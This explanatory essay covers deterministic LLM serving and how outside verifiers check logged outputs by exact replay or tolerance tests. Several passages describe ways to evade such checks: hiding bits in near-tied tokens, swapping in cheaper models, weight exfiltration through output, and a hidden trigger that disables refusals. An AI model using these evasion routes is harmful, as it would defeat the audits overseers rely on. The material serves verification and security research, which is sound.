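Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so an engine that uses only whole numbers can split its sums in any way without changing the result. Karim's engine, tritify, rounds each weight once to one of 531,441 levels and stores the scale separately. It replaces functions such as the exponential with precomputed tables. Karim ran the 107-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air with tritify on three machines, none of which could hold the whole model in memory. The hash at every layer matched that of a single-machine run.

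The whole-number version of GLM-4.5-Air takes up 427 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, twice as much as a 16-bit version. Karim does not claim a gain in speed. With every optimisation on, the engine took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model about 200 times smaller than GLM-4.5-Air. The match between a CPU and a GPU so far covers only a single matrix multiplication.

Batching could still make outputs differ, because tritify scales the incoming numbers by the largest of them before each multiplication. If a server put several users' requests into the same matrix, one user's large value would change the scale, and therefore the rounding, for everyone else. Karim's claim covers only a fixed input and schedule, which excludes this case.

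### Vosti: a definition of determinism

A busy server varies more than the batch size. It may split a long prompt into chunks whose size can depend on the load. It may compute the values for a token while reading a prompt, when it handles many tokens at once, or while writing an answer, when it usually handles one. It may also reuse stored values from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin and colleagues define determinism so that none of these choices may affect the output.

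Their definition starts from a fixed configuration W, which covers the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. At each position in an answer, the system produces a record of all the logits, bit for bit, and the chosen token. Take any two runs under W, and in each run a new request with the same prompt and the same starting state for its random numbers. List the records of each request in order, and call the lists V₁ and V₂. The system is deterministic if, for every such pair of requests,

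V₁ is a prefix of V₂, or V₂ is a prefix of V₁

A prefix is the beginning of a list, or the whole list. The definition allows lists of different lengths because one run may have got further than the other. If one request has 40 records so far and the other has 100, the 40 records must be identical to the first 40 in the longer list.

### How the existing modes perform

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 against this definition on an Nvidia H200 with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in the GPU language Triton. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison with both kernels, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with FlashAttention 3. With the Triton kernel, the logits SGLang computed when reading a text matched those it computed when writing the same text in only 3 of 384 comparisons, because it uses different algorithms for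 reading and writing.

Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, gave much worse results. The table shows how many comparisons matched in every bit.

| Engine | Batch size | Prompt chunks | Reading or writing | Reused text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
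| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

With FlashAttention 3, vLLM's batch-invariant mode failed about a third of the batch comparisons. Qin and colleagues trace some of these failures to layers in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Whether the kernel applies the window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and applying it changes how the kernel divides up the work. One user's long prompt can therefore change the rounding in another user's answer.

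The test is strict. It uses random prompts with lengths chosen to provoke mismatches, and it counts a difference in any bit of any logit, which often won't change a token. Qin and colleagues say a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. But mismatches do mean an operator can't assume that a mode that passes on one model will pass on another.

### What Qin and colleagues prove about Vosti

Vosti fixes its kernels and their settings at startup and runs only configurations in the verified set. Its engine, which schedules requests and manages stored values, is written in Rust. Qin and colleagues use Verus, a proof checker for Rust, to prove that every value the engine stores equals what the model would compute from scratch for the same text.

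This is true at the start, when nothing is in storage, and they prove that each step keeps it true. A request can reuse stored values only if its text matches the earlier text exactly, token by token. The engine writes new values only where they can't overwrite anything that another request needs. It follows that whenever a request produces an output,

logits = Forward(W, history)

where history is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and Forward is the computation from scratch. Other users' requests do not appear in this equation. Two requests with the same prompt and the same random state therefore get the same first logits and the same first token. That gives them the same history for the second token, and so on to the end of the shorter answer.

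The engine proof assumes that each kernel processes a request the same way in any batch. A separate program proves this by comparing two runs of a kernel, one on a full batch and one on a single token. In a matrix multiplication, both runs start the token's totals at zero and add the products in blocks of the same size and order. If the totals agree before a block, they agree after it, so they agree at the end. Z3, an automated logic solver, checks that the blocks in the two runs match.

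Attention is harder to make bit-identical. When the server processes a whole prompt at once, the kernel may process blocks of later tokens that are masked out for an earlier token. Qin and colleagues prove that in Vosti these extra blocks do not change any bit of the earlier token's running result. But in vLLM's Triton kernel, such a block can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, which affects later rounding.

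The proofs depend on parts that Qin and colleagues assume are correct, including the translation of the kernels into a form the solver can handle, the link between the two proofs, the Triton compiler and the GPU. The proofs also depend on the values entering attention being finite, which Vosti does not check at runtime. A compiler bug that changed the order of addition would break determinism even if both proofs were valid.

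Testing covers some of that gap. Qin and colleagues ran the 784 comparisons in the table's last row on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and all 5,488 matched. This is evidence that the trusted parts work correctly for those models on that hardware. The proof also takes a lot of work to write. It has about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of engine code, although a large server can check it in under a minute.

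### Vosti's speed and limits

Vosti generates text at 1.36 to 3.19 times the speed of vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it processes prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. Qin and colleagues also simulated long sessions in which users keep returning to the same material, as they do with coding assistants. Vosti finished these 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both programs.

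Vosti suits this workload because more than 90% of the running time went to generating output. It would have a smaller advantage, or none, in a service that processes long documents and gives short answers. An operator could choose SGLang's deterministic mode for speed, but would have to accept mismatches on models such as Gemma3-4B.

Vosti runs on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models. It also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.5-Air, which send each token through only some parts of the network, called experts. In some designs, an expert can handle only a limited number of tokens at a time, so other users' tokens may fill it up and change the computation itself, not just the rounding.

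### How far each guarantee reaches

In the table, "software updates" asks whether an answer from before an update would still match one from after it.

| Method | Repeated runs | Batch sizes | Hardware | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang modes | Yes | Depends on the model | No | No |
| 32-bit and LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly always | Nearly always, on two GPU types | No guarantee |
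| *LLM-42* | Yes | Yes, on request | No | No |
| MarginGate (Chu and colleagues) | Yes | Tokens only, in calibration tests | No | No; needs recalibration |
| *EigenAI* | Yes | Yes, by design | One GPU type | No; versions are fixed |
| Whole numbers (Karim) | Yes | Only with a fixed schedule | Yes, on two CPU types | Yes, in principle |
| Vosti (Qin and colleagues) | Proved | Proved | No | No; needs new checks |

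An update can change a system's answers even if both versions are deterministic, because the new version may add numbers in a different order. Integer arithmetic avoids this if the new version keeps the same rounding and scaling rules.

People who use a model through a provider's API usually can't see or control any of this. To promise them identical bits, the provider would have to fix the seed and also identify the model version, the type of GPU and the software. The records that *EigenAI* returns with each answer identify all three.

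### The same function each time

These methods aim to make a server compute the same function each time, but they don't affect whether that function gives good answers. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zero for every logit, and the same token every time, would satisfy their definition. In the nerve-agent example, suppose the logits for "I" and "Sure" are so close that the order of addition decides which token the model picks. With ordinary kernels, the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Fixing the order makes it do the same thing every time, which could be to comply.

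## The argument that certification requires reproducible outputs

In the single-author preprint *On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dunham makes the strongest claim for bitwise determinism, arguing that identical output across different hardware is both necessary and sufficient for an AI system to be trustworthy. If Dunham is right, nobody could certify a server whose answers vary with rounding, however well it behaves. Dunham's remedy is an engine that computes in whole numbers, as Karim's does.

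### Checking by comparison

The argument is that reproducible outputs let an outsider check an operator's claims. Suppose an operator reports that its chat model refused a request for nerve-agent instructions, and a regulator reruns the request on another machine. If honest runs always produce identical output, a match supports the report and a mismatch shows that something is wrong, perhaps because the operator used a different model or altered the log. If honest runs can differ, the regulator can't tell whether a mismatch came from fraud or from rounding.

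*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of devices that answer questions offline from a stored collection of documents, argues more narrowly that exact verification requires a model's computations to be reproducible to the last bit. None of the systems it measured met that condition. PyTorch's results varied with batch size on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. ONNX Runtime, another program for running models, gave different 32-bit results on different processor designs. The results of a version using 8-bit whole numbers varied with the other inputs in the batch, so whole-number arithmetic alone did not make results reproducible.

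The word "exact" limits that conclusion to one way of checking. Dunham claims more broadly that trust in general requires bit-identical output.

### Trust entropy

Dunham measures how far a system falls short of determinism with a quantity called trust entropy. Suppose a request produces answer A in 90% of runs and answer B in 10%. Two independent runs disagree if they produce A and then B, or B and then A, which has a probability of

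2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

More generally, if output i has probability pᵢ, the chance that two runs both produce it is pᵢ². The chance that they agree on some output is the sum of these squares. Trust entropy, H, expresses that chance in bits:

H = −log₂ Σᵢ pᵢ²

chance of disagreement = 1 − 2^(−H)

For the 90% and 10% case, the sum of squares is 0.82, H is about 0.29 bits, and the second formula gives back 18%.

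The formula is exact because H is the probability of agreement expressed on a different scale. Information theorists call H collision entropy. The more familiar Shannon entropy is about 0.47 bits for the same two answers, and using it in the formula would give an incorrect disagreement rate of 28%. Bits are convenient because they add across independent choices. If an answer contained five independent choices like this one, H would be about 1.43 bits, and two runs would disagree 63% of the time.

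Trust entropy can be much higher for long answers. Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. These counts put the trust entropy between 3.7 and 6.3 bits and imply that two runs would disagree at least 92% of the time.

The formula assumes that both runs draw from the same probabilities, but a regulator's rerun may have different ones. Suppose the operator's busy server gives A 90% of the time, while the regulator always runs the request alone and always gets A. They disagree 10% of the time, rather than the 18% the formula gives. If the regulator's chip always gives B, they disagree 90% of the time. The general chance of agreement is Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of output i on the operator's and regulator's machines. Trust entropy therefore depends on the traffic and hardware behind each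 run as well as on the model.

It also takes no account of what the outputs say. The table compares four hypothetical systems that receive the same nerve-agent request.

| Possible answers | Chance that two runs disagree | Trust entropy | How often it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe, always the same | 0% | 0 bits | Always |
| One refusal, or a recipe once in 1,000 runs | 0.2% | 0.003 bits | 0.1% of runs |
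| Two equally likely refusals | 50% | 1 bit | Never |
| Ten equally likely refusals | 90% | 3.3 bits | Never |

Trust entropy ranks the most dangerous system as the most trustworthy and the two systems that never comply as the least trustworthy. A buyer who used it to compare their safety would choose the wrong one.

### Is checking without determinism intractable?

Dunham also claims that, without determinism, checking an output becomes an intractable search over possible outputs. If an answer contained 40 steps at which rounding could decide between two tokens, and each choice could go either way regardless of the others, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible texts. That is too many to generate and check against the logged answer.

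But the regulator already has the logged answer and doesn't need to generate any others. A single pass of the model over the whole text is enough to compute the logits at every position. The regulator can then check whether each logged token had the highest logit, or came close enough for drift to explain the choice.

That check establishes only that the answer is plausible. It is harder to determine whether some permitted order of additions would have produced exactly this text, because there are so many possible orders, and Dunham's point about search is somewhat persuasive here. The verifier can avoid this search if the operator recorded the order or enough information to reconstruct it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that popular serving programs are deterministic once the verifier knows the conditions of the run, and that logging the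 batch size adds one whole number to the log for each pass through the model.

A server's output can change with the batch and the chip, but a verifier who knows both can still reproduce it bit for bit. Exact checking therefore requires the output to be a fixed function of the prompt and the recorded conditions, but the output need not be the same on all hardware. This weakens the necessity claim even for exact checking.

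### Where equality enters the theorem

In the trust entropy formula, a check fails whenever two honest runs return different outputs. A system can therefore pass every check only if its honest runs never differ, so the need for determinism follows almost immediately from the definition. The theorem is about checking whether outputs are equal, and it applies to trust in general only if that is the right test.

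The nerve-agent rule doesn't require bitwise-identical outputs, because the regulator wants to know whether the model refused, not which words it used. If the regulator compared labels instead of bits, the last two systems in the table would pass every check, despite their high trust entropy.

Someone could still defend bitwise equality because checking it requires no judgement. Two people can disagree about whether an evasive answer counts as a refusal, and a program that labels answers makes mistakes, but two files are either identical or not. This is an advantage when checking whether a logged answer is authentic. To decide whether the answer was safe, though, somebody has to judge its content at some point, even if the answer is reproducible.

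### Properties of one run and of pairs of runs

Computer scientists have a general way to distinguish a rule such as "never outputs a recipe" from determinism. A trace is a record of one run of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, which can be read as the acceptable ones. A system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. The paper defines a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties, so a hyperproperty can place conditions on all of a system's possible runs taken together, including how they relate to one another.

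Let R be the set of all runs a system can produce. The safety rule is a condition on each run:

for every run r in R, the output of r contains no recipe

Determinism is a condition on each pair of runs:

for every r₁ and r₂ in R, if their inputs are equal, their outputs are equal

Qin and colleagues use a definition of this second form for Vosti, with the hardware and software held fixed. Dunham's requirement is stricter because it also covers pairs of runs on different hardware.

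A system does not need to be deterministic to satisfy a rule of the form "never outputs X". Its outputs can vary as long as X is not among the outputs it can produce. For example, a system that always refuses a request for X, but in one of two wordings, satisfies the rule even though its exact output is not reproducible.

If every answer a server can give is a refusal, fixing the order of operations does not make it more compliant with the rule. The change might even produce an answer the old server never gave, because a new kernel can add numbers in an order the old kernels never used.

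A supporter of determinism can reply that it is hard to know what every possible run would do. On a deterministic server with greedy decoding, one test shows what the model will always answer to that exact prompt in that environment. If the server's outputs can vary between runs, one test shows only one of the possible answers, so the tester needs more evidence, such as repeated runs or a proof that the logit gaps are larger than any possible numerical drift.

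This is a good argument that determinism makes evidence easier to gather, but it applies only to tested prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A test of 5,000 prompts leaves nearly all of them untested, and a claim about the rest needs a proof or a statistical argument whether or not the server is deterministic.

The distinction also affects what an operator can enforce while the system is running. A filter can check each answer before the user sees it and block any that contains a recipe, because that rule applies to each run separately. The filter can make mistakes, and if it is a neural network, drift can affect its decisions too. Determinism is harder to monitor, because an operator cannot tell from a single answer whether another run would have differed. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018)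 that standard methods for checking a running system cannot monitor properties that relate several runs.

### Safety requirements that do compare runs

Some requirements that matter for safety concern more than one run. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness as areas where nobody can judge a system from individual runs. These cases support reproducibility better than the nerve-agent rule does, though none of them requires identical output on all hardware.

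Information flow comes closest to supporting this argument. Suppose a hospital and a law firm share a server, and the hospital's request changes the batch size, which changes the wording of the law firm's answer. This probably leaks very little information about the hospital's request, but a strict rule that one customer's output must reveal nothing about another customer's input would forbid it.

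To satisfy that rule, the server must be batch-invariant in everything a customer can see. If customers see only text, the tokens must not depend on other requests. If the server also returns token probabilities, other requests must not change any digit it shows. Outputs may still differ between two types of GPU, as long as other customers' requests don't determine which GPU handles the job. Sampling can remain random, as long as other requests don't affect the probabilities.

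Robustness usually means that a small change to the input does not cause a large change in behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a request should still refuse it if the user adds a typo. Determinism does not guarantee this, because it only ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer. A deterministic model can consistently refuse the original request and comply with the misspelled one.

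Checking for equal treatment also requires comparing runs. If two people submit identical loan applications, a bank may want its model to give both the same decision. Drift between runs could push one application over a threshold but not the other. The bank needs the decisions to match, but the wording of the explanations can differ.

Clarkson and Schneider say that trace properties cannot express service level agreements, in which a provider promises a certain standard of service. If a provider promises an average response time below one second, nobody can tell from a single response whether it has kept or broken the promise. A claim that a model complies with fewer than one in a thousand dangerous requests also describes the runs as a group, and a system whose answers vary can satisfy it.

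### Why identical output is not sufficient

The first system in the table, which always gives the same recipe, meets Dunham's condition if its output is bit-identical on every chip. Any regulator can rerun a request to confirm that the log is accurate, and therefore that the model is dangerous.

Determinism is compatible with other failures. Qin and colleagues note that their definition does not require a server to finish or even start a request, so a server that never answers counts as deterministic. A model with a hidden trigger that switches off its refusals can also be deterministic, and if none of the tests contains the trigger, rerunning them exactly will never reveal it.

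The sufficiency claim is easier to defend if trust means only confidence about where an output came from. A bit-identical rerun is strong evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer, but only for the answers that somebody reruns. If a dishonest operator substitutes a cheaper model for 100 answers and a regulator rechecks a random 1% of all answers, the operator has about a 37% chance of escaping detection.

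Karim also built a whole-number engine but makes more limited claims for it. Turning agreement between honest runs into a guarantee against a dishonest server remains future work. Karim adds that a server can see the data it processes, so being able to verify its work does not keep the data private.

### Where reproducibility helps in practice

Reproducible outputs still help people build, test and investigate AI systems. The kind of determinism they need depends on the job and is often weaker than identical output on all hardware.

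Debugging is the simplest case. An engineer who changes one line of serving code and gets a different answer needs to know whether the change caused it. Comparing the answers won't show this if long answers often diverge anyway. Qin and colleagues describe a related problem for operators, who can't reproduce a user's request if the answer depended on the load and the stored values at the time. Determinism across repeated runs and batch sizes on one type of machine solves both problems.

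Regression tests are also easier to interpret on a deterministic system. Suppose a model refused 5,000 dangerous prompts before an update and complies with ten of them afterwards. If drift between runs alone would flip an average of five, and the flips are independent, ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The developer therefore has only weak evidence that the update did harm. If both versions are deterministic, drift between runs cannot explain any of the ten.

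Even then, the developer doesn't know whether the new version is less safe. An update can change the order of additions, which may flip the model from refusing to complying on prompts where it was already close to complying. Some of the ten losses could have happened this way, and other borderline prompts might have flipped to refusal. To find out, the developer has to look at the logit gaps or test more prompts. Exact comparison works best for updates that shouldn't change any outputs, such as a new way of scheduling requests with the same kernels.

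Incident investigators can also use exact reruns to check logs. Suppose a log shows that a model refused a request. If the system is bitwise deterministic and a rerun produces the same refusal, that supports the log. If the output differs, the investigator can rule out ordinary variation between runs and look for a different model, a different environment or a false record. On a server whose outputs normally vary, the investigator would learn very little from a slightly different refusal.

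Determinism is most valuable when money or legal fault depends on the result. *EigenAI* describes numerical variation as imperceptible in everyday applications but "catastrophic" in a system where parties verify each other's work. Suppose a contract penalizes an operator whenever a rerun gives a different output. If the model gives one answer in 90% of runs and another in 10%, an honest operator would pay after 18% of checks. With the answers about Feynman, the figure would be at least 92%. Trust entropy suits this purpose because it gives the rate of false accusations when the penalty depends on strict equality and both runs take place under similar conditions.

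If the contract accepted small differences instead, a dishonest operator might exploit them. If a checker accepts either of two nearly tied tokens, the operator can choose between them to send a hidden message, one bit at a time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists this as one way an operator under inspection could misuse variation that nobody can verify, along with changing the serving software without reporting it and running secret computations in an unreported part of the batch.

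Its remedy allows different machines to produce different bits. The paper reports that software can emulate how several Nvidia GPUs round, which lets a verifier reproduce a run without owning the same chip. The rounding errors serve as a signature of the hardware and software the operator used. If all machines gave identical results, as Dunham wants, an answer would be easier to check, but its rounding errors would no longer indicate which hardware and software produced it.

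### What the EU AI Act requires

The provisions on consistency and record-keeping in the European Union's AI Act do not explicitly require bit-identical outputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery.

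The phrase "in those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the requirement is to maintain a level of performance. A system that is correct 95% of the time this year and next year performs consistently in its accuracy, even if it words its answers differently. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to these requirements, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 25059, which describes robustness as an ability to maintain something. That description fits this reading.

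According to the European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems should be "resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults". A provider would have little reason to make a system resilient to inconsistencies if the law allowed none. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory introduction, ties consistent performance to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Since ordinary servers are not batch-invariant by default, it would be hard to argue that the recital generally requires bitwise determinism. That could change for some uses if deterministic serving became cheap and common.

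Drift could still put a provider in breach of Article 15, which requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a short mathematics test varied considerably across hardware and batch settings. A provider who measured accuracy in the best of those settings and declared it for all of them would mislead customers. The provider could prevent this by making the system deterministic, or by testing the settings that customers will use and declaring a figure that holds across them.

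Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. They should help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

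A provider can record an event without being able to reproduce it. If a credit-scoring system stores each application, the decision, the time and the model version, an inspector can trace a disputed decision even if a rerun would give a slightly different score. The inspector would learn more from an exact rerun, and one could argue from the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" that some uses need one, but Article 12 does not require exact reruns in general.

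These obligations take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so Articles 12 and 15 would apply to the chat model in the nerve-agent example only if someone used it in a high-risk system.

Practitioners also describe trust as more than repeatability. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a participant who worked for a retail bank wanted a process that goes to plan and that others can audit and trace. Another, who worked on insurance decisions, wanted security and results that were repeatable or well grounded. A third, who modernises companies' software, did not trust AI at all and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality checks. Such checks can catch a bad answer whether or not the model would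 repeat it.

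## Checking a past output by exact replay or within a tolerance

An outside verifier who reruns a logged request can compare the results in two ways. In exact replay, the verifier accepts the log only if the rerun gives identical bits. In a tolerance check, the verifier also accepts differences that numerical drift could explain.

Both checks can catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Moonshot AI compared other companies' deployments of its model Kimi K2 with a reference version, and some reached only 61% to 72% similarity in how the model used external tools. At Anthropic, a bug blocked the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone found it, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

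In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the operator ran the right computation, without anyone having to rerun it. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 13 minutes of proving per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Exact replay on ordinary servers

*EigenAI* proposes a separate pool of verifiers for each type of GPU, because exact replay with its fixed-order kernels gives different hashes on different types.

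In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows that exact replay can also work with ordinary kernels. Cankaya rented Nvidia GPUs from two cloud companies and ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Transformers, another common program for running models, without turning on any determinism settings. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical values, including in a test of ten runs on each of seven GPU models. Results also matched between different cards of the same GPU model, and between the H100 and H200, which share a design.

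Cankaya found one exception, a kernel for compressed weights that has cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Qwen3-8B's results varied with this kernel but were identical with another. An operator who wants exact replay has to avoid such kernels.

To make a run reproducible, the operator has to record:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
- how the server split the model across GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
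- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every pass through the model

The verifier also needs the prompt and, for sampled text, the seed and the sampling settings. Most of this stays the same from one request to the next, and only the batch size changes constantly.

Small software updates don't always change a model's results. On an A100, versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, gave identical bits. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, however, the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%.

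Logging only the batch size may not be enough to reproduce an output on every model. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, but Qin and colleagues found with Gemma3-4B that their length can. When a server reads some prompts and writes other answers in the same pass, Cankaya's list also requires the operator to log what each request was doing and how long its text was, or to record whole batches.

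This record lets the verifier avoid the intractable search that Dunham describes. If a server handles up to 64 requests at once, a verifier without the record might have to try as many as 64⁶⁰⁰ sequences of batch sizes to check a 600-token answer.

### Replay on a different chip

A verifier without the right GPU could rerun the request on another type and allow for the difference in rounding. To test how much this allowance would hide, Cankaya changed one setting at a time on an A100 and replayed each run on an H100. Switching between two methods of compressing the weights produced a difference more than 20 times the ordinary difference between the chips. Changing the batch size or the number of GPUs that shared each multiplication had no visible effect beyond the ordinary difference. A verifier with the wrong chip therefore couldn't tell whether the logged batch size was correct.

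Cankaya's solution is a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and reproduces every rounding step of the GPU. Some GPU operations, such as exponentials, use approximations built into the chip, so Cankaya measured the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input and stored them all in a table. The program also has to add numbers in the same order as each GPU kernel.

Cankaya's program reproduced one attention block of Qwen3-4B on an A100 with no differences in about 71 million values. It also matched a full pass through the model for short texts. It failed in one test on an H100, where 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed for a 100-token text. Nvidia's library had used a kernel that the program does not cover. The program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models.

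Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are in total. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day would occupy about three server CPUs, and that emulation would require at least ten times as much computation. These CPU estimates come from counting operations, and the actual computation needed could be higher.

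### How a tolerance check works

Karvonen and colleagues designed their check for verifiers who can't match every detail of the operator's system. It applies to a common method of seeded sampling, in which the server adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total.

In the nerve-agent example, "I" has a logit of 8 and "Sure" has a logit of 6. Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for "I" and 2.2 for "Sure". Adding these to the logits gives 8.3 and 8.2, so the verifier expects "I". If the logged token is "Sure", it is only 0.1 behind, which drift could easily explain. If the random numbers were 0.3 and 0.5, "Sure" would be 1.8 behind. On Llama-3.1-8B, only about one in 10,000 honestly generated tokens was that far behind.

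Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks "Sure" 12% of the time, so a logged "Sure" would not look suspicious. Knowing the seed lets the verifier rule out most answers that ordinary sampling would allow. Karvonen and colleagues show that a dishonest operator can hide the use of a cheaper model from a check based on average probabilities, but their seeded check still detects it.

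The verifier needs only a single pass over the prompt and the logged answer, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating text. It computes each position from the logged tokens before it, so one token flip doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than in honest test runs.

### False alarms and missed deviations

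Karvonen and colleagues state that over 98% of tokens match exactly between operator and verifier, but their detailed results vary more than this. In their table of results, the verifier always runs vLLM on an H200 GPU.

| What the operator ran | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared setup, same GPU type | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Declared setup on an A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
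| Declared setup in other software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Stored values cut to 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, an honest run in different software matched less often than a run with the wrong temperature, so no minimum match rate could be set that would accept the honest run and reject the other. Even using the wrong seed left most tokens unchanged, because the model gave them probabilities close to 1.

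The size of each mismatch gives the verifier more information than the match rate does. The table below shows how well the averaged scores separated faulty runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones on several GPU setups, with the false-alarm rate held below 1%. A table value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Deviation | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
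|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored values cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's summary gives a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that score also counts thresholds that produce many false alarms. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a regulator who checked 10,000 honest batches of tokens would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

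The verifier missed the temperature change even after 10,000 tokens because honest runs on different GPU setups varied too much from one another. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A tolerance check therefore works better the more closely the verifier can reproduce the operator's environment.

Someone must also decide which differences count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left the other software out of their main honest group for Qwen3-30B-A3B because its results differed about as much as those with 8-bit stored values. Including it would have made the 8-bit change harder to detect. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026), which covers systems that chain several steps, sets a separate tolerance for each step. The verifier reruns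 a step several times and accepts the record if the median difference is within that step's limit.

Exact replay would reject all four deviations in the table as soon as a recorded logit or token differed. It would also reject an honest run if the run used an A100 and the verifier used an H200 without emulation, or if the run followed an unrecorded software update. Exact replay therefore misses few deviations but needs a complete record. A tolerance check can work without one, but it misses small changes.

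An operator can make a tolerance check more sensitive by sending a short fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. With fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and 8-bit stored values from about 16 tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the text and the internal values belong together, not that the model chose the text.

A failed check does not show what caused the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B. Two companies' results were close to what their advertised number formats would produce. The other three differed more, but two of them were adding an older system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), which probably explained much of the difference. A large difference was therefore evidence of a different setup, but not necessarily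 a worse one.

### Why the last bits matter for security

Any difference that a verifier tolerates leaves room for undeclared information or computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much. Its design aims to stop an intruder who controls a server from sending out the model's weights. A separate server rechecks a random sample of logged answers and flags tokens that drift is unlikely to explain.

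In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, drift left more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. A stricter limit gives an intruder less room to hide data in the output but flags more legitimate tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what unchecked output could carry, so stealing the weights this way would take at least 200 times as long.

The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. At 1%, the server would flag about five tokens in every honest 500-token answer. At 0.01%, it would flag about one token in every 20 such answers. The higher rate would overwhelm a security team that investigated every flag, while the lower one might be manageable.

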